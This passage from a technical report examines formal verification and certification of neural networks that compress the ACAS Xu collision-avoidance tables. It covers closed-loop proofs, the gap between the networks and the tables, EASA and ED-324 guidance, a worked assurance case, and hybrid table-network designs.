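Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and halved the rounding steps for position and speed. The program checked 3.7 million sets in 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. The proof failed for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and the search found the trace at 964 ft/s.

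The proof covers few realistic flights. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that current standards limit ground speed to 600 knots, or about 1,013 ft/s. Nearly all of the proved range is faster than that. The intruders in three of the four traces also exceed the limit, while the fourth flies at 390 ft/s. The test was still fair to the prototype networks, because Bak and Tran took their speed ranges from the networks' training data.

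The proof also holds only if the device rounds the measured state in the same way before running the networks. The device would then behave like a very large table while storing only a few megabytes.

The program also checks for collisions only once a second, so it could miss one that occurs between checks. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft collision circle in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. The collisions they found are still valid, since each occurs at one of the checks.

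### Why random simulation finds so few

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same ideal conditions, in 100 batches of 1.5 million for each vertical case. Batches averaged 17.07 collisions in level flight, but only 0.07 when $\tau$ was counting down, because the starting value of $\tau$ also has to be exactly right. At the lower rate, a single batch has about a 93% chance of containing no collisions.

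The simulations were also misleading about which speeds are dangerous. In 150 million level-flight simulations, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452 ft/s or an intruder slower than 928 ft/s. The backward search found level-flight collisions with an ownship at 882 ft/s and with an intruder at 390 ft/s.

These rates are much lower than the 1.5 near collisions per 10,000 encounters in the earlier studies, but the figures are not comparable. The earlier simulations concentrated on encounters likely to end in a near miss and included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders. Bak and Tran drew starting states evenly from the whole range, so most of their simulated aircraft never came close to each other.

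Turning intruders are much harder to avoid. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) found about 8 collisions per million random level-flight encounters with a straight-flying intruder, but 410 to 600 per million when the intruder kept turning at a constant rate. They note that no advisory system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that deliberately steers towards the ownship. They considered full verification beyond current tools, even for straight-flying intruders. The backward search can handle straight-flying intruders, but it depends on rounding the state, which becomes impractical for systems with many inputs.

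### Earlier and narrower proofs

Julian and Kochenderfer had already proved the safety of HorizontalCAS in 2019. This simpler, open-source imitation of ACAS Xu has 40 networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. They fixed the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s and worked forwards in time. They divided the possible states into 74 million cells and used ReluVal to find every advisory that a network could issue anywhere in each cell. From these advisories they computed which cells the aircraft could reach in the next second, and they repeated this until no new cells appeared.

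The analysis took 227 processor-hours and proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 ft apart. Because it accounts for every state in a cell, the proof holds for the networks themselves without rounding. It also covers the time between checks, since two aircraft closing at no more than 385 ft/s cannot go from 1,046 ft to 500 ft within a second.

At the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most about 2.2 processor-hours. Their method used about a hundredth of the processor time, but it proved the weaker result for the rounded system.

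The HorizontalCAS proof failed when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly inexact turns. To restore it, they reduced the MDP's penalty for alerts, computed a new table and retrained the networks. The new networks alerted more often, and the proof held for turn-rate errors of up to 0.2 degrees per second. It still failed for aircraft of equal speed and for position errors of 5%. A failed proof does not mean that a collision is possible, because the method overestimates the set of states the aircraft can reach.

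VerticalCAS, a similar system that issues climb and descent advisories, shows how a test of single decisions can be too strict. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) defines an advisory as acceptable if a stronger or opposite one a second later could still prevent a collision. It reports a search of 42,032 small regions that found unacceptable advisories in about 9% of them, many where the advisory changes from "climb" to "descend". In some places, climbing is acceptable only on one side of a point and descending only on the other, so a network passes only if its decision changes at exactly that point. Any approximation error, however small, shifts the change and produces a counterexample.

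In a closed-loop study, Julian and Kochenderfer proved smaller VerticalCAS networks safe against intruders in level flight. When they allowed the pilot to react up to three seconds late, the proof failed because the networks could keep reversing their advisories. They restored the proof by adding a rule against reversing more than once.

Other studies have verified the ACAS Xu networks for narrower sets of encounters. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) presents a forward analysis that covers every instant, not only whole seconds. In its test case, both aircraft fly at the same altitude, at 700 and 600 ft/s, and the ownship first detects the intruder at 8,000 ft. In a head-on encounter, that leaves about six seconds to react. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez,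 Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proves the ownship safe in all ten of its level-flight scenarios, each with a small uncertainty in the starting position. These proofs cover only a tiny part of the operating range, so they do not conflict with the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

### Compression error or a flaw in the table?

The title of Bak and Tran's paper calls the compression unsafe. The collisions show that the networks are unsafe, but not that compression made them so, because Bak and Tran did not test the original table. Outsiders usually cannot test it. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, for instance, reports that the training data are unavailable and instead uses samples of the networks' own outputs in its experiments.

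The trace with the slow intruder gives some evidence that the compression caused the collision. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean directly behind, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes errors in networks trained on HorizontalCAS, and suggest removing it by using the sine and cosine of each angle as inputs. However, a perfect copy of the table might also switch advisories there, because turning left and turning right can be equally good when the intruder is directly behind.

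Other evidence suggests that the lookup table itself is a source of unsafe advisories. Its policy minimises expected cost, including the cost of alerts, but does not guarantee safety in every encounter. In the HorizontalCAS study, the networks were safe when aircraft did not turn exactly as advised only after a change to the MDP used to generate the table.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) had access to a set of ACAS Xu tables. Four of the ten standard properties that researchers test on the networks fail on at least one of these tables, so an exact copy of the tables would fail them too. Earlier work had proved several of these four properties for some of the networks.

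Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks gave the same advisory in 92–99% of the states where the table's advisory is clear of conflict, but in only 57–70% of those where it is a turn. These figures probably overstate the compression error. The five tables contain about 90 million states each, while the prototype table had 120 million in total, so the networks almost certainly learned from a different table. The 2016 network reproduced 90–94% of the turn advisories in the table used to train it.

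Their main result is a way to compress the tables while preserving every advisory exactly. A binary decision diagram finds the advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests on the binary digits of the rounded state, and stores identical parts only once. The five tables shrink from 4.7 GB to about 12 MB, which is five times the size of the networks but far below 120 MB. However, the diagrams do not store the scores, so they cannot yet handle several intruders at once.

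Some of the collisions might also have occurred because Bak and Tran's closed loop uses the networks' advisories directly, whereas the complete system adjusts the scores first.

Someone with access to the prototype table could check whether it avoids the collisions in the four published traces. The traces last 356 seconds in total, so this would take a few hundred lookups. If the table does not avoid the collisions, a network with zero compression error would also have collided.

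## Using the bounds in certification

An aviation authority approves a system if the applicant can show that it is safe in all the conditions it may meet in service. A worst-case error bound can be part of the evidence, but the authority has to know which states the bound covers, which safety requirement it supports, and whether it holds for the program on the aircraft or only for the network before compression.

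A learned component's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which it must work as expected. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the ODD as crucial to the developer's argument, partly because it determines which data the developer must collect. The ODD is easy to define for a network that replaces a table. Pagetti (2023), for example, defines the ODD of the ACAS Xu networks by the table's input ranges. If engineers have proved a bound for only part of the ODD, they must extend the proof, restrict the system's use or protect the rest of the ODD in another way.

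Linking the bound to requirements is harder. In conventional software, engineers trace each piece of source code to the requirement it serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) points out that this does not work for a trained network, because no human designed its details. Nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. If the network copies a table, engineers can use a partial substitute and trace each region of states to the table entries the network must reproduce there.

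### Rules and drafts in late 2026

Most of the aviation-specific material on machine learning is still in draft or not binding. The EU's AI Act, however, has been law since August 2024, and it amended the EU's basic aviation regulation (European Union Aviation Safety Agency [EASA], 2026). To apply the Act to aviation, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07), but these are not adopted rules. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, for the separate areas of aviation, would follow in 2026, but EASA's September 2026 list of recent work does not include one.

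The most detailed guidance on compression is in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It is not binding, but EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the new rules, names it as their basis. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The consultation closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still described the new issue as proposed.

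The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2025 they were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

In the 2025 draft, the first issue of the standard covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. This includes networks trained to imitate a table or an MPC law, but the draft leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue. It also covers no assurance level above C. Aviation assigns these levels by the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) down to E (no effect on safety). Applicants therefore could not use the standard for a controller whose failure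 could directly cause a crash.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out general principles in a 2024 roadmap, including introducing AI step by step and using industry standards. In August 2025, the SAE and EUROCAE committee presented its draft at an FAA technical meeting. Neither the roadmap nor the meeting created specific requirements for compressed networks.

### What EASA asks about pruning and quantisation

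EASA's Issue 02 distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the executable version on the target device. If pruning or quantisation may affect the trained model's behaviour, the applicant should document the change and assess its effect as part of training, before the final tests. When converting the model for the device, the applicant should make only changes that preserve its behaviour and performance, such as choosing a fixed-point number format. The applicant sets tolerances for the difference between the two models' outputs and returns any change that affects behaviour to the training stage.

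The worst-case compression error is the natural quantity to compare with such a tolerance. EASA does not prescribe a value for the tolerance, so the applicant has to justify one and can derive it from a closed-loop analysis.

The applicant should also list the properties that conversion must preserve and verify that they still hold after conversion. EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. However, EASA says in its advice on robustness that formal methods currently appear limited to local evaluations. The small input boxes in most of the compression experiments support this. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, no regulatory guideline yet specifies which tools or methods would satisfy EASA's objectives.

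Under another objective, an applicant who has not fully verified the model's properties on the target device should analyse how the device's hardware and software differ from those used for training. Testing every input combination on the device, where feasible, would make this analysis unnecessary.

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may perform in operation than in development. It notes that the usual theory gives bounds too large to be useful for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. A bound on the worst-case output error avoids this problem for controllers that imitate a known reference, because it also limits the average error over any mix of states the aircraft meets.

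However, the guidance does not require a worst-case bound. Its completeness checks include evaluating performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. If this means ordinary pairwise testing, then for five variables with ten levels each, 121 well-chosen tests out of 100,000 possible combinations can cover every pair of values. *Neural network verification methods for closed-loop ACAS Xu properties* (Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) is much stricter, stating that such networks cannot be certified for aircraft unless someone can exhaustively verify that they are safe.

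### A worked assurance argument

An assurance case sets out an argument for a claim about a system, with evidence for each step. For example, the earlier system, whose state grows by 20% per step without control, might be required to keep its state between −1 and 1 from any start between −0.8 and 0.8. The reference controller $\kappa(x) = -0.7x$ halves the state at every step, so the state stays between −0.8 and 0.8, which leaves a margin of 0.2 for all errors.

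Errors of up to $w$ per step add up to at most $2w$, so the requirement is met if $w$ is at most 0.1. Uncertainty in the growth factor, which is known only to lie between 1.15 and 1.25, accounts for 0.05 of this, leaving 0.05 for errors in the command.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The modelled system stays within 0.8 under the reference controller | Calculation by hand | Staying between −1 and 1 is what safety requires |
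| The trained network is within 0.006 of the reference controller | Mixed-integer program over all states from −1 to 1 | The program's constants are valid and its numerical errors negligible |
| The device's program is within 0.003 of the trained network | Sound compression bound over the same states | The chip follows the arithmetic in the proof |
| Rounding the measured state changes the reference command by at most 0.0007 | 0.7 × 0.001 | The sensor's total error is at most 0.001 |
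| The real next state is within 0.05 of the prediction | Measured growth factors | The measurements cover wear, load and weather in service |
| The real state stays within 0.92 | 0.8 + 2 × 0.0597 | The device applies each command on time |

The compression error uses only 0.003 of the tolerance. With the other errors unchanged, the applicant could justify a tolerance of up to 0.043 for the difference between the trained and the deployed network, which would allow much coarser rounding. Most of the total error of 0.0597 again comes from the model, and the value in its row is based on measurements instead of a proof.

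The argument works only where the bounds in every row hold. The two network bounds must cover every state the real system can reach, including those between 0.8 and 0.92 that the reference system never visits. If the training error comes from a statistical test that covers 99% of starting states, the final claim can cover at most 99% of them, and only at the test's confidence level. The engineers could also merge the second and third rows by comparing the device's program directly with the reference controller, but EASA's guidance would still call for a comparison with the trained model.

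### Replacing a robot's controller

*Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) presents a method for proving that a robot's control software still behaves correctly after a neural network replaces one of its controllers. In the case study, a self-balancing Segway robot, the network replaces a PID controller, which computes its command from the measured error, the error's accumulated sum and its rate of change.

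RoboChart is a graphical language for designing robot software, with a precise mathematical meaning. The controller that the network replaces must run in cycles and keep no memory between them. The new system conforms to the original if it communicates in the same way and its output values differ from the original's by at most a constant ε. Conformance covers more than a bound on the network alone, because a network with accurate outputs could still halt the robot if its software component refused an input while another component was waiting to send it.

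To prove conformance, Attala describes the old and new controllers with contracts. Each contract specifies what must hold for the controller to work, which communications it accepts while waiting, and what holds at the end of a cycle. Comparing the contracts yields the conditions to prove. The proof assistant Isabelle handles the general reasoning, and the network verifier Marabou checks stronger conditions that concern only the network's outputs. Because these are stronger than necessary, a network can fail Marabou's check and still conform. Attala does not automate the translation from the diagrams into this logic, leaving that to later work.

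The proof replaces the worked argument's rows on the network's error and adds the timing and order of communications. It does not show that the PID controller balances the robot well. It also compares the two versions only for the same sensor readings, so it does not establish how far the robot's motion changes when small differences in the motor commands alter later readings. The device's arithmetic needs a separate allowance. When Attala ran Java, C++ and Python versions of the network on 30,000 test inputs, their outputs differed by up to 0.000001.

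### Keeping the table where the network is unverified

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid controller that uses neural networks wherever a proof shows that they agree with the lookup table, and uses the table everywhere else. Damour and colleagues divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table. For each box, they check whether the network can issue only the advisories that the table gives at the corners, for every input inside the box. The device stores a list of the boxes that fail, along with their table entries. In flight, it chooses between the network and the table by checking whether the current state lies in a listed box.

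Majumdar and colleagues used a similar list of exceptions for synthesised controllers, but checked only the centre of each cell. Here the proof covers every state in a box, so the device does not have to round the measured state.

Damour and colleagues fixed the ownship's speed at 438 ft/s and the intruder's at 414 ft/s, with both aircraft at the same altitude. This left 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast but approximate tool, took about 15 minutes per design and settled most of the areas where the scores were far apart. Two exact tools then took 48 to 63 hours on the remaining boxes.

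Each listed box takes 24 bytes. For the existing ACAS Xu networks the list took up 974 kB, which implies about 41,000 failed boxes, or 13% of the total. For networks that the researchers trained themselves, it took up about 4 kB, or roughly 170 boxes. The existing networks may have done worse partly because they were trained on a different version of the table. The 24 bytes store only a box's position. Storing five 16-bit scores at each of its eight corners would add 80 bytes per box, which is still very little for 170 boxes. Pagetti reports that using networks reduces the overall size from 4 GB to 3 MB.

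The check by Damour and colleagues proves less than their claim that the hybrid's outputs will be exactly the same as the table's. In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, and the network must reproduce it. In the others, the check accepts any advisory found at a corner. If the advisory is a left turn at one corner and a right turn at another, the network may output either anywhere in the box. The check also covers only the final advisory. A network can produce the right advisories from the wrong scores, and the full system needs the scores to handle noisy sensors and several intruders.

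The fixed speeds are a further limitation. Damour and colleagues argue that they are usually the worst case, because the table's decisions are similar for slower aircraft. But most of the closed-loop collisions that Bak and Tran found involved an intruder much faster than 414 ft/s. Covering all speeds in the table would mean checking 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate and on the same hardware, this would take eight to ten months, possibly longer because the speeds would then vary within each box.

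The proposal also includes an assurance case with about 120 elements. Its starting point is that authorities have recognised the tables as part of a standard, so the tables' decisions can serve as the requirement for the network. Within the case, Damour and colleagues raise the objection that standardised data may not be enough, so they also add simulations that compare the hybrid with the original table in whole encounters. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, turned this kind of argument into reusable patterns for the draft of ED-324, but warned that the final standard may require changes.

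Damour and colleagues trained and tested on the whole table because they wanted to reproduce it as closely as possible. This could cause difficulty with EASA, which asks that test data for safety-related uses share no points with the training data. A proof for every box makes a separate test set largely unnecessary, but EASA's guidance contains no explicit exception for this case. It does allow the test data for such substitute models to come entirely from an accurate model instead of real measurements.

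### If the specification is wrong

The main objection to certifying a controller by its closeness to an optimum is that the optimum may itself be unsafe. Suppose the true growth factor in the worked example is 1.8. The reference controller then multiplies the state by 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1 at every step. From 0.8, the state reaches 0.88, 0.968 and then 1.065, which violates the requirement at the third step. A network that copied the reference controller without error would also violate it. The objective can be wrong too. Boniol and colleagues found that some of the ACAS Xu tables themselves fail properties that researchers test on the networks.

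One reply is that engineers can verify the requirement directly, without a reference controller. Cofer (2023) describes a Marabou check of a collision avoidance network, which showed that the ownship did not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. A comparison with an optimal controller would reveal this fault only if the optimal controller turned away in the same situation.

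Direct verification does not depend on the rewards or costs, but someone still has to write the right requirement. Checks of single decisions need no model of the aircraft's motion, but they leave out how decisions combine. A closed-loop proof holds only for the modelled aircraft. Direct verification would therefore not have revealed the wrong growth factor in the example.

Checks during operation can detect when the model is wrong. The device can compare its prediction of the next state with the measurement and hand over to a backup controller if the difference is too large. In the example, the model predicts that the state will move from 0.8 to 0.4, but it moves to 0.88. The difference of 0.48 is far above the permitted 0.05. If the backup now applies the strongest command, −1, the state falls to 1.8 × 0.88 − 1 = 0.584. The check works here because it detects the fault while the backup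 can still recover. Above 1.25, even the strongest command could not have stopped the state from growing. The designer therefore needs to know something about how the real system behaves when the model is wrong. EASA's September 2026 paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect unexpected behaviour and declining performance after deployment, and such a check would be part of the answer.

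The guard must not depend on the part of the specification it is supposed to protect against. In the hybrid ACAS Xu design, the fallback consists of entries from the original table. It corrects the network where the two disagree, but if the table's advisory is unsafe, the fallback issues the same advisory.

An error bound does little for certification if the network approximates a new controller whose specification no authority has examined. The effort may be better spent on verifying the requirements directly. A bound is more useful if an authority has already accepted the reference controller and the applicant wants to replace it with a smaller program. The applicant then has to show that the replacement changes nothing that mattered to the approval. An error bound can show this if the reference controller met its requirements by a known margin. If it only just met them, the applicant has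 to show that the replacement makes the same decisions, or verify the requirements again.
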